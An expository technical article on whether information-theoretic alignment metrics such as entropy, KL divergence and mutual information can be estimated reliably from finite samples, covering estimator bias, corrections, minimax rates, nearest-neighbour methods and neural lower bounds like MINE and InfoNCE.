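# Can information-theoretic alignment metrics be estimated from finite samples?

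## What is being measured, and what an estimate can promise

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what the people who build and use it intend. An alignment metric is a number proposed as evidence of whether a system does this, or of how well someone specified the intention. Many of these metrics come from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon set out in 1948. They are entropies (how unpredictable something is), divergences (how far apart two probability distributions are) or mutual informations (how much can be learned about one thing from another). For example, one measures how far training has moved a language model from an earlier version, and another measures how much can be learned about a model's final answer from its written reasoning.

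The textbook definitions assume that the probabilities are known, but in practice they are not. Someone measuring a language model has only samples, such as ten answers to a question or a few thousand logged conversations, and cannot list every text the model could have written, along with its probability. The reported figure is therefore usually an estimate. Statisticians studied how close such estimates come to the defined quantity long before anyone asked the question about AI. *Empirical Estimation of Information Measures* (Verdú, 2019), a survey of that literature, traces one idea still in use back to 1958.

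### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

One small example can carry all the definitions. A writing assistant receives many instructions, half of which ask for a brief answer and half for a detailed one. Let X be what the instruction asks for and Y what the assistant delivers. Suppose the true probabilities of the four combinations are these:

| | Y = brief | Y = detailed |
|---|---|---|
| X = brief | 0.4 | 0.1 |
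| X = detailed | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The assistant complies 80% of the time.

The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −ln p, which is zero for a certain outcome and grows as the outcome gets rarer. Entropy is the average surprise:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A variable that always takes the same value has zero entropy. If a variable's alphabet, the set of distinct outcomes it can take, has k members, its entropy is at most ln k, which it reaches when all k are equally likely. In the example, X and Y are each a fair coin toss with entropy ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The pair (X,Y) has an entropy of 1.194 nats, less than the maximum of ln 4, or 1.386, because matches are more likely than mismatches.

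Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after someone has seen Y:

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x,y) ln p(x|y)

A reader who sees a brief answer can infer with probability 0.8 that the instruction asked for one. The remaining entropy is 0.500 nats.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes. It is the average log ratio of their probabilities, with the average taken under P:

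KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if an outcome that is possible under P has zero probability under Q. Let P be the assistant's behaviour when the instruction asks for brevity (0.8 brief, 0.2 detailed) and Q its behaviour over all instructions (0.5 and 0.5). Then KL(P‖Q) is 0.193 nats, while KL(Q‖P) is 0.223 nats. The divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense because it depends on the order of the distributions.

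Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here that is 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193 nats, or 0.278 bits. The KL divergence between the actual joint table and the table that would hold if X and Y were independent, with 0.25 in every cell, gives the same number: 0.8 ln(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 ln(0.1/0.25) = 0.193. The two formulas give identical results when the probabilities are known, but they lead to different procedures when the probabilities are unknown, because the first requires estimating two entropies and the second requires estimating a ratio.

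Mutual information measures dependence of any kind, so it cannot by itself distinguish an assistant that reliably follows its instructions from one that reliably does the opposite. If an assistant did the opposite of its instructions 80% of the time, the two columns of the table would be swapped, but the mutual information would still be 0.193 nats.

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is the information that X and Y share once Z is known. It matters for language models because a prompt influences everything that follows it. If the question is about chess, the model's reasoning and its answer will both mention chess, so they share information even if the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning. Conditioning on the prompt removes this shared influence.

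Some metrics replace the KL divergence with total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and never exceeds 1. The total variation between the joint table and the independent one is 0.3. As *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains, this is the largest difference between hit rate and false-alarm rate that any yes-or-no rule for telling true pairs from shuffled ones can achieve. The rule "the answer matches the instruction" achieves it, accepting 80% of true pairs and 50% of shuffled ones. A function trained to tell the pairs apart, usually a neural network, is called a critic.

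All these measures of dependence obey the data-processing inequality. For mutual information, this means that if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), so no processing of Y can add information about X. Suppose a grader records whether each of the assistant's answers was brief or detailed, and gets 10% of them wrong at random. The grader's record matches the instruction 74% of the time, and the information about the instruction falls from 0.193 to 0.120 nats. Verdú notes a similar law for the KL divergence, which cannot increase when both variables are passed through the same function. Sorting texts into a few categories before measuring may therefore reduce the quantity being measured. Lossless relabelling leaves the information unchanged. The lecture notes at MIT OpenCourseWare prove this by applying the inequality first to the relabelling and then to its reversal. Neither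 step can raise the information, and together they restore the original variable, so neither can have lowered it.

The law also gives limits without any data. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a designer whose true preferences over outcomes form a reward function R. The AI system optimises a proxy reward R̂, which depends on R only through some message M, such as a file of human choices between pairs of outcomes. The chain R → M → R̂ implies that if M is k bits long, I(R;R̂) is at most k bits. With a file of 10,000 bits, the proxy can carry at most 10,000 bits (about 6,931 nats) of information about what the designer wants.

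### Estimators and their errors

An estimator is a rule that turns samples into a number. Its bias is the gap between its average over many repetitions of the sampling and the true value. Its variance measures how much the number scatters from one repetition to the next. The mean-square error is the squared bias plus the variance. Statisticians usually judge an estimator by its worst mean-square error over all the distributions the samples might come from, because the user does not know which one is real.

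The simplest rule is the plug-in estimator, which replaces the true probabilities with observed frequencies. Suppose an auditor has ten records of the writing assistant. If the four cells of the table, read row by row, hold 4, 1, 1 and 4 records, the frequencies match the true probabilities and the estimate equals the true value, 0.193 nats. Counts of 5, 1, 0 and 4 are also quite possible, and they give 0.423 nats. Counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3 give 0.020 nats. The three samples differ by at most two records in any cell, yet the largest estimate is about 20 times the smallest. Collecting more records eventually fixes this, because the plug-in estimate of an entropy converges to the true value when the alphabet is fixed and finite. At any finite sample size, however, the average estimate of the entropy is below the true value.

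Another common rule estimates the divergence between two language models, P and Q, from the probabilities they assign to each text. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes drawing M texts from P, computing ln[p(text)/q(text)] for each, and taking the mean. This Monte Carlo estimator is unbiased, and its variance is the variance of a single log ratio, divided by M.

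An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value. In the KL example, with distributions (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5), each draw gives a log ratio of either +0.470 or −0.916. The expected value is the true divergence, 0.193, but the standard deviation of a single draw is 0.555, nearly three times as large. With two draws, the estimate has a 36% chance of being negative, although a KL divergence never is. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.055, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 3,100 draws. This example has only two outcomes, and the log ratios for long texts can vary far more.

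### A value, a bound or a ranking

Some people who compute such a number need the value itself, within a stated tolerance. One example is an engineer who sets a limit, in nats, on how far training may move a model.

Others need only an upper or a lower bound, depending on what they want to show. To show that a model has stayed close to its reference model, the version from before alignment training, an auditor needs an upper bound on the divergence. A lower bound can only show that the model has moved. For mutual information, a lower bound is often the more useful one, because the aim is to show that the reasoning and the answer share at least a certain amount of information.

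*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) defines a certified lower bound on mutual information. Let B be a rule that computes a number from N samples of (X,Y). B is a certified lower bound if, for every possible distribution of (X,Y), the true I(X;Y) is at least as large as B's output with probability at least 0.99 over the draw of the samples. The 0.99 is a chosen confidence level. The guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution or the set of values the data can take. A rule that always returns zero meets this definition, because mutual information is never negative. The usefulness of a certified bound therefore depends on how large it can be when the true mutual information is large.

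In machine learning, "lower bound" also has a weaker meaning that is easily confused with the stronger one. For any choice of critic, certain formulas give a number that provably does not exceed the mutual information, provided the averages in the formula are computed exactly. A user who has only samples must approximate those averages, and the result can exceed the mutual information. McAllester and Stratos treat this as two separate inequalities, the first of which holds automatically, while the step from exact averages to sampled ones needs its own guarantee.

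Other users only need the cases in the right order: which of two assistants follows instructions more closely, or which answers deserve a second look. Suppose a second assistant complies 70% of the time, which makes its mutual information 0.082 nats. An estimator that doubled every value would be useless for a budget but would still rank the first assistant higher. Errors shared by all cases don't affect the order, but errors that differ between cases can change it, for example if the estimate rises with answer length and one assistant writes longer answers. A common score for rankings is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case from the group that should score higher does score higher than a randomly chosen case from the other group. The AUC depends only on order, so a high AUC is no evidence that the values are right.

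An estimator without guarantees may work well for ranking, and perhaps for more. McAllester and Stratos themselves propose one, a difference of two estimated entropies. It is neither an upper nor a lower bound, but they argue that it can give sensible values where certified bounds cannot.

### What the person measuring can observe

The feasible estimators also depend on what one can access, which is often only samples. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, measure the ambiguity of a programming task by having a model write many programs for it, grouping the programs that behave alike, and computing the entropy of the groups. Because they do not know each group's probability, they use its frequency in the sample, which makes this a plug-in estimate. Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026), in *Measuring What a Specification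 Determines*, use a simpler statistic, the rate at which independent implementers of one specification make the same decisions. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, choose clarifying questions by how much information the answers are expected to provide. Samples can also be whole trajectories of an agent, as in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), where empowerment means the agent's ability to influence its surroundings.

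With fuller access, the user also sees log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to texts. The Monte Carlo estimator above requires them from both models. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) evaluates three information-theoretic ways of scoring responses, among them a difference of entropies and a score based on total variation. The difference of entropies requires log-probabilities, which only some model providers release. Because the total-variation score requires only a critic's verdict on whether two responses have the same source, it works with any model that answers questions.

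Even with access to log-probabilities, some quantities still have to be estimated. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) can look up the probability of an output given a particular piece of reasoning. But computing its probability given only the prompt would require averaging over every line of reasoning the model might have produced, so they use a group of 16 instead.

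Semantic entropy, the entropy of a model's sampled answers after grouping those with the same meaning, can be estimated with or without access to the model's likelihoods. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a discrete variant that uses only the share of answers in each group. The implementation in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, weights answers by their likelihoods when these are available and equally when they are not. Two published semantic entropy figures may therefore come from different estimators.

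Finally, one of the variables may never appear in the data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the developers' true objective as unobserved, with training driven by a proxy built from human annotations, AI labels or automatic checks. In the running example, the column for X would be blank. The quantity I(R;R̂) of Marklund and colleagues has this problem. It is exactly defined, and their model treats R as a random variable, but no one can collect pairs of true and proxy rewards to estimate it from. *Intent Formalization* (2026) addresses the same problem in software, where the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. It uses a set of tests in place of the user and checks whether the specification accepts the correct outputs and rejects altered ones. This can be measured, but it reflects the user's intention only as far as the tests do.

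The main proposals and their requirements are as follows.

| Metric | Quantity | Access required | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from a reference model | KL divergence | Samples and both models' log-probabilities | Amini and colleagues |
| Dependence of output on written reasoning | Conditional mutual information, given the prompt | Samples and log-probabilities | Anwar and colleagues |
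| Empowerment of an agent | Conditional mutual information, averaged over states | Samples only | *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* |
| Semantic entropy | Entropy over groups of answers | Samples; log-probabilities optional | *Semantic Entropy Probes* |
| Ambiguity of a requirement | Entropy over groups of programs | Samples only | Jia and colleagues |
| Determinacy of a specification | Rate of agreement | Samples only | Grynets and colleagues |
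| Worth of a clarifying question | Expected drop in entropy | Samples only | Kobalczyk and colleagues |
| Information in a proxy reward | Mutual information | True reward never observed | Marklund and colleagues |
| Information shared by two responses, by critic | Total variation | Samples only | *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* |
| Information shared by two responses, by entropies | Mutual information | Samples and log-probabilities | *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* |

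## Estimating by counting and by nearest neighbours

More than half of the metrics in the table require only samples. The simplest method for these is the plug-in estimator, which relies on counting alone. Statisticians have studied the pattern of its errors since the 1950s.

### Why counting underestimates entropy

Two tosses of a fair coin show how the plug-in estimate of entropy can be too low on average. The true entropy is 0.693 nats. The tosses agree half the time, which gives an estimate of zero, and differ the other half, which gives exactly 0.693. The average estimate is 0.347, half the true value, because no sample gives an estimate above 0.693 to offset the zeros.

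Entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, so the average entropy of several different distributions is lower than the entropy of their average. Observed frequencies match the true probabilities on average but vary from sample to sample, so entropy estimated from them is too low on average.

The size of the shortfall follows from an identity that Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, uses. If p is the true distribution and p̂ the observed frequencies, then

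H(p̂) = H(p) + Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ) ln pᵢ − KL(p̂‖p)

The sum in the middle averages zero. The bias is therefore minus the average KL divergence of the sample from the truth, which is never negative. For large samples this divergence is close to half of Σ (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ. Each squared difference averages pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N, where N is the number of samples, so with S possible outcomes the whole sum averages (S − 1)/N. This gives

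bias of plug-in entropy ≈ −(S − 1)/(2N)

To this order, the bias depends on the number of possible outcomes, not on their probabilities. Paninski also proves that the bias lies between −ln(1 + (S − 1)/N) and zero at any sample size. For the two coin tosses, the actual shortfall is 0.347, compared with 0.25 from the approximation and a maximum of 0.405 from Paninski's bound.

### False information between unrelated variables

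Plug-in mutual information is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), with all three entropies estimated by counting. The pair (X,Y) has the most possible outcomes and so the largest shortfall, and the formula subtracts it. If X has Sx values, Y has Sy values and every combination can occur, the three biases add up to

[(SxSy − 1) − (Sx − 1) − (Sy − 1)]/(2N) = (Sx − 1)(Sy − 1)/(2N)

Suppose an auditor sorts prompts into ten topics and answers into ten styles, and topic and style are independent. The true mutual information is zero, but the average estimate from N records is about 81/(2N) nats, which is 0.04 with 1,000 records and 0.4 with 100.

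At 100 records, the table averages only one record per cell, and the approximation starts to fail. If all topics and styles are equally likely, the exact average is about 0.48 nats, a fifth of the largest possible value, ln 10 or 2.30. In *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, Wu and Yang (2014) quote the next term of the expansion from the older literature. This term contains the sum of 1/pᵢ, so it grows quickly as outcomes become rarer. In this example it adds 0.08 nats at N = 100 and less than 0.001 at N = 1,000.

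False information can also reverse a ranking. If a second assistant uses 20 styles instead of ten, and neither assistant responds to the topic, the expected scores at 1,000 records are 0.086 nats for the second and 0.041 for the first.

Counting makes unrelated variables look related, but its bias can also be downward, contrary to what some earlier writers thought. Paninski points out that the formula changes when some combinations never occur. If Y is an exact copy of X, for example, only ten of the 100 cells are ever occupied, and the estimated information equals the estimated entropy of X, which is slightly too low.

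### Narrow error bars around wrong values

The variance of the plug-in estimator is small compared with its bias. Replacing one record changes two counts by one each, which moves the estimated entropy by on the order of (ln N)/N. Antos and Kontoyiannis used this fact in 2001 to show that the variance is at most about (ln N)²/N, regardless of the number of outcomes. The bias, however, grows with the number of outcomes.

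In the example with 100 records, the estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.05 nats around an average of 0.48. An error bar of two standard deviations would run from 0.38 to 0.58, far above the true value of zero. Resampling the same records reproduces the scatter but does not remove the bias. Paninski, who worked with recordings of neurons, concluded that error bars in earlier work were probably misleadingly small, and urged authors to report both the number of samples and the number of categories. By Paninski's rule of thumb, bias dominates the worst-case error until N reaches roughly S²/(ln S)², which is about 21,000 samples for 1,000 outcomes.

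Valid confidence intervals for mutual information exist for small alphabets. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) first bounds how far the observed frequencies can be from the true ones, and then how much the mutual information can change over that distance. The resulting intervals hold at any sample size and for any distribution on a known finite alphabet. One of the paper's tests matches a writing assistant that complies 90% of the time, with a true mutual information of 0.368 nats. From 100,000 records, the simplest formula gives a 95% interval from 0.265 to 0.475. A refined version that uses the observed frequencies gives 0.358 to 0.382, which is about three times as wide as the actual scatter of the estimates. The simple formula soon becomes useless with larger alphabets. For two ten-valued variables and 1,000 records, its margin is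 3.2 nats on either side, which is more than the whole possible range.

Paninski gives a short proof that no estimator using a fixed number of samples, N, is unbiased for entropy or mutual information under every distribution. The average of any estimator is a sum over all possible samples of the estimator's value times the sample's probability. Each of those probabilities is a product of N of the pᵢ, so the average is a polynomial in the pᵢ. Entropy and mutual information contain logarithms and are not polynomials, so the average cannot equal them for every distribution. Some other measures of dependence are polynomials and have unbiased estimators. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) studies one of these, which is based on determinants.

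An estimator of mutual information also cannot avoid overestimating on average unless it sometimes returns negative values, which mutual information cannot take, or always returns zero. When X and Y are independent, their mutual information is zero, so a nonnegative estimator whose average never exceeds the true value must return zero for every sample that independent variables could produce. Independent variables could produce any sample, so the estimator must always return zero. Paninski's result concerns averages, so it does not rule out bounds that are allowed to fail with a small probability.

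### Corrections for what the sample missed

The Miller–Madow correction, published in 1955, adds back the first-order bias:

H_MM = H(p̂) + (Ŝ − 1)/(2N)

Here Ŝ is the number of distinct outcomes in the sample, because the true number is usually unknown. The correction works well when every outcome has appeared many times. But in the ten-by-ten example with 100 records, the sample fills only about 63 of the 100 cells on average, so the correction is too small and about 0.26 nats of false information remain.

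When the alphabet is far larger than the sample, the correction helps little. For a million equally likely outcomes and 100 samples, the plug-in estimate is about 4.6 nats, while the true entropy is 13.8. Paninski shows that Miller–Madow adds only half a nat here. The jackknife, which extrapolates from how much the estimate drops when each record is left out in turn, adds one nat.

Another approach estimates the total probability of outcomes that don't appear in the sample. *Estimating the Unseen*, by Valiant and Valiant, traces it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If f₁ outcomes appear exactly once in N samples, the Good–Turing estimate of this unseen probability is f₁/N. The estimated coverage of the sample is C = 1 − f₁/N.

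Chao and Shen built this into an estimator for ecological surveys in 2003:

H_CS = −Σ C p̂ᵢ ln(C p̂ᵢ) / [1 − (1 − C p̂ᵢ)ᴺ]

The sum runs over the outcomes in the sample. The factor C shrinks each frequency to leave some probability for unseen outcomes. The denominator is the estimated chance that outcome i appears at least once in N draws. Dividing by it gives more weight to rare outcomes, which stand in for similar ones the sample missed. Strimmer, in *entropy.ChaoShen*, the manual page of a software implementation, identifies this weighting as the Horvitz–Thompson method from survey statistics.

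Suppose ten sampled answers fall into five groups of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Three groups appear once, so the estimated coverage is 0.7. The plug-in entropy is 1.36 nats, Miller–Madow gives 1.56 and Chao–Shen gives 1.81. Which estimate is closest to the true entropy cannot be determined from the data alone, but McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that plug-in values tend to be too low for language models' answers. If all ten answers were different, the estimated coverage would be zero and the Chao–Shen formula would be undefined.

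A shuffling test needs no bias formula. The auditor keeps the list of topics fixed, shuffles the list of styles, and computes the mutual information again. This removes any real connection between topic and style but keeps the sample size and the frequencies of each. Several hundred repetitions show what values the estimator returns when topic and style are unrelated. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are at least as high as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation. In the ten-by-ten example, the shuffled values would centre on 0.48, so an original value of 0.48 would not suggest a real connection. For conditional mutual information given the prompt, the auditor must shuffle only among records with the same prompt, or the prompt's influence will look like a real connection between topic and style.

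The test keeps the false-alarm rate at the chosen level at any sample size, but it can miss a real dependence and does not measure how strong the dependence is. Some users subtract the average shuffled value from the estimate to correct for bias, which is right only when the variables are nearly independent. If the style were an exact copy of the topic, the plug-in estimate from 100 records would average 2.26 nats, close to the true 2.30, and subtracting the shuffled average of 0.48 would lower it to 1.78.

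### How many samples the best method needs

In 1958 Roland Dobrushin objected that the plug-in method estimates every probability to obtain one number, which should be easier to estimate on its own. Paninski proved in 2004 that fewer than S samples can be enough, but did not show how. In 2011 Valiant and Valiant gave the first explicit method and proved that no method can do fundamentally better.

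Wu and Yang then worked out, up to constant factors, the smallest worst-case mean-square error any estimator can achieve. Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2014), in *Minimax Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions*, independently found an estimator that achieves it without knowing S.

| | Worst-case mean-square error | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in estimator | (S/N)² + (ln S)²/N | More than about S |
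| Best possible estimator | (S/(N ln S))² + (ln S)²/N | More than about S/ln S |

In each row the first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Only the bias improves. Jiao and colleagues describe this as enlarging the sample from N to N ln N, so that 1,000 samples are equivalent to about 6,900. They also note that Miller–Madow, the jackknife and the common Bayesian smoothing methods still need more than about S samples.

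The plug-in method errs mainly on rare outcomes, because the curve −p ln p is infinitely steep at p = 0. For those outcomes, better estimators replace the curve with its best-fitting polynomial, which can be estimated without bias. A higher degree reduces the bias from the imperfect fit but increases the variance, and a degree of about ln N balances the two. For common outcomes, the plug-in method with a small correction is good enough.

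The proof that no estimator can do much better constructs pairs of distributions that differ in entropy but produce almost indistinguishable samples. Valiant and Valiant (2015), in the journal version of their work, show that there is a constant c such that, for large alphabets, no estimator given c·S/ln S samples can get within 0.35 nats of the entropy of every distribution with a success rate of even 51%.

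The gain is useful for a few thousand categories. With S = 10,000, the number of samples needed drops from the order of 10,000 to the order of 1,100. But if the outcomes are texts, S is the number of possible texts, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. Dividing by ln S, which is about 216, still leaves more than 10⁹¹ samples.

When all the samples are different, the counting estimate depends only on the sample size. For 100 different texts, the plug-in entropy is ln 100, or 4.61 nats, whichever model wrote them. For 100 different prompts with 100 different answers, the estimated mutual information is ln 100 + ln 100 − ln 100, also 4.61 nats, whether or not the answers are related to the prompts. Shuffling the answers among the prompts doesn't change this estimate, so the shuffling test cannot detect even a perfect connection.

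These results are for the worst-case distribution, and real ones may be easier. Jiao and colleagues note that if all outcomes are known to be equally likely, about √S samples are enough, because the size of the alphabet can then be estimated from the number of repeats. For 20-token texts that is still 10⁴⁷ samples. When a model nearly always gives the same answer, we can't tell from the sample whether its entropy is easy to estimate. Suppose a model answers "yes" 99% of the time and otherwise writes one of the 10⁹⁴ texts at random. Its entropy is 2.22 nats, nearly all of it from the rare 1%. There is a 37% chance that 100 samples will all be "yes", and the estimate is then zero.

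The rates are also of limited use for planning an audit. They leave out constant factors, so they show how the required sample size grows but not whether, say, 5,000 records are enough. They assume independent samples, but 1,000 logged conversations from 20 users may carry much less information than 1,000 from separate users. They apply only when nothing but samples is available. With access to log-probabilities, one can average −ln p(text) over sampled texts to get an unbiased estimate of the entropy without counting.

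Without that access, the usual solution is to sort the texts into a small number of groups. By the data-processing inequality, the true mutual information between the groups cannot exceed that between the texts. Paninski analyses counting this way, as a series of lower bounds that improve as more data allow finer groups. The basic theory requires the analyst to choose the groups before seeing the data. Choosing the grouping that gives the highest score on the same records adds a further upward bias. Even with ten groups on each side, about 4,000 records are needed to bring the false information down to 0.01 nats.

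### Nearest neighbours for numerical data

Some data consist of numbers that never repeat exactly, such as embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent texts. The traditional approach is to divide each variable's range into bins and count the points in them. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger identify two systematic errors in this method in *Estimating Mutual Information*. Wide bins blur the relationship between the variables, and narrow bins hold too few points for reliable frequencies, so reducing one error increases the other.

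Their alternative uses distances between points and adapts to the density of the data. For each data point (xᵢ, yᵢ), the method finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a small number and the distance between two pairs is the larger of their distances in X and in Y. It then counts how many points lie within that distance in X alone, nx, and in Y alone, ny. The estimate is

I = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(nx + 1) + ψ(ny + 1)]

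where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Roughly, then, the estimate is the average of ln[kN/(nx·ny)]. If X and Y are independent, the chance of being close in both is the product of the separate chances. That makes nx·ny about equal to kN, and the estimate is about zero. If they are dependent, points that are close in X tend also to be close in Y, the counts are smaller, and the estimate rises. Using the same distance for the pair and for each variable makes some of the errors cancel.

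Kraskov and colleagues tested the method on simulated normal variables with correlations from 0 to 0.9. The error shrank as N grew, and for independent variables the average estimate was indistinguishable from zero at every sample size. They found the same for independent variables with other distributions and conjectured, without proof, that it always holds. If they are right, the method avoids the false information that counting produces, although individual estimates still scatter around zero.

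Strong dependence causes the opposite problem. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, prove that this family of estimators needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the true information. Their proof for a second version of the Kraskov formula, which differs slightly in how it counts, is only a few lines long. The region around each point contains its k nearest neighbours by construction, so neither nx nor ny can be smaller than k. Putting the smallest possible counts into the formula shows that the estimate can never exceed ln(N − 1) + (k − 1)/k. For two numerical variables, an estimate within ε of the true value I therefore requires

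N ≥ e^(−(k−1)/k) · e^(I − ε) + 1

With k = 1 and 1,000 samples, the estimate cannot exceed 6.9 nats. If the true value is 20 nats, getting within 0.1 nats takes at least 440 million samples. In simulations, Gao and colleagues found that the number of samples actually needed was higher but grew at the same exponential rate.

They trace the failure to the assumption that points are spread evenly within each small neighbourhood. When Y is almost a function of X, the points lie along a thin line and leave most of the neighbourhood empty. Their correction fits a tilted rectangle to the nearest neighbours and uses its smaller volume. In tests with 5,000 samples and several kinds of curve, the corrected estimate kept rising as they reduced the noise, after the original had levelled off. The corrected estimate can exceed the ceiling because it assumes that the relationship is nearly straight at small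 scales, and it is less accurate where that assumption fails. It also needs at least as many neighbours as the data have dimensions, or the rectangle has no volume. Embeddings with hundreds of dimensions therefore need hundreds of neighbours for every point, and the relationship may not be straight over the region those neighbours cover.

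## Lower bounds learned by neural networks

*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) puts the practical limit of counting and nearest-neighbour methods at about ten dimensions for X and Y together, far fewer than a typical embedding has. The usual alternative is to train a neural network as a critic. *Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) proposed the best-known version, MINE, and argued that it scales to high dimensions and large samples.

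### From a critic to a number

Mutual information is the KL divergence between the distributions of true pairs and shuffled pairs. An auditor who has only records can sample from both, because the records are the true pairs and shuffling them produces the others. A neural network called the critic, T(x,y), gives each pair a score. Each training step draws a batch of records, shuffles a copy of it, puts the scores into a formula, and adjusts the network to raise the result. With exact averages, the formulas below never exceed I(X;Y) for any critic, so the critic with the highest result gives the closest estimate.

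David Barber and Felix Agakov published the simplest formula in 2003. It uses a model q(x|y) that predicts x from y:

I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) + E_paired[ln q(x|y)]

E_paired is the average over true pairs. The bound falls short of the true value by the average KL divergence between the true p(x|y) and the prediction q(x|y), so it is exact when the predictor is perfect. For the writing assistant that complies 80% of the time, a predictor that assumes 70% gives a bound of 0.167 nats, compared with the true value of 0.193.

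The formula requires H(X), which an auditor rarely knows. One exception is an experiment in which the auditor draws instructions at random from a list of k, so that H(X) equals ln k. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that the formula can also compare how much two variables reveal about the same X, because H(X) is the same for both and cancels. The comparison is fair only if the two predictors are about equally good.

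Poole and colleagues derive the other formulas from this one. They set q(x|y) = p(x)e^T(x,y)/Z(y), where Z(y) is the average of e^T(x,y) over values of x drawn independently of y. The unknown H(X) then cancels, but the average of ln Z(y) remains. Replacing it with the logarithm of the average can only lower the result, and gives the bound of Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan, which MINE uses:

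I(X;Y) ≥ E_paired[T] − ln E_shuffled[e^T]

High scores for true pairs raise the first term, and high scores for shuffled pairs raise the second, which is subtracted. The best critic is the log ratio ln[p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y))], plus any constant. In the example, a critic that scores 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch gives 0.8 − ln 1.859 = 0.180 nats. The log ratio scores 0.470 for a match and −0.916 for a mismatch, which gives the full mutual information of 0.193 nats.

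XuanLong Nguyen, Martin Wainwright and Michael Jordan removed the logarithm. Since ln z is never more than z/e,

I(X;Y) ≥ E_paired[T] − E_shuffled[e^(T−1)]

For the same critic, this bound is never higher than the Donsker–Varadhan bound. With the scores of 1 and 0, it is only 0.116 nats. But replacing both averages with sample averages introduces no bias if the critic was fixed beforehand. Its best critic is exactly 1 plus the log ratio.

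InfoNCE, from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), turns estimation into a multiple-choice test. For each x in a batch of K pairs, the critic scores all K values of y, only one of which belongs to that x:

I(X;Y) ≥ E[ln( e^T(xᵢ,yᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ e^T(xᵢ,yⱼ)) )]

The average runs over the pairs in a batch and over many batches.

| Bound | Averaged over paired data | Averaged over shuffled data |
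|---|---|---|
| Barber–Agakov | ln q(x\|y) | Nothing |
| Donsker–Varadhan (MINE) | T | e^T, then a logarithm |
| Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan | T | e^(T−1) |
| InfoNCE | T | e^T over K − 1 mismatched pairs and the true pair, then a logarithm |

### Why InfoNCE cannot exceed ln K

The sum over j contains the true pair's term, and every other term is positive, so the sum is at least e^T(xᵢ,yᵢ). The ratio is therefore at most K, so its logarithm and any average of such logarithms are at most ln K.

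The limit is 6.9 nats for K = 1,024, however good the critic and however many batches the auditor averages. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove that InfoNCE falls short even below this ceiling. In nats, their result is that it cannot exceed

I − ln(1 + (e^I − 1)/K)

If the true information is 6.93 nats and the batch size K is 1,024, InfoNCE can reach at most 6.24. The shortfall is small only when K is much larger than e^I. If the true information is 10 nats, K must be at least 22,026 even for InfoNCE's upper limit of log K to reach that value, and a batch of that size has about 485 million pairs to score. Poole and colleagues note that a critic that embeds x and y separately and multiplies the results needs only 2K passes through a network, but in their tests such critics were less accurate with some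 of the other bounds.

The ceiling also keeps InfoNCE stable, because no single batch can raise the estimate much. If the critic's scores lie between −M and M, each batch gives a value between −2M and ln K, so a standard inequality for averages of bounded quantities can turn the average over batches into a certified lower bound. For example, suppose M = 5, K = 100 and there are 100,000 records not used in training. These make 1,000 batches, and subtracting 0.70 nats from their average gives a certified bound at 99% confidence, which can never exceed 3.9 nats.

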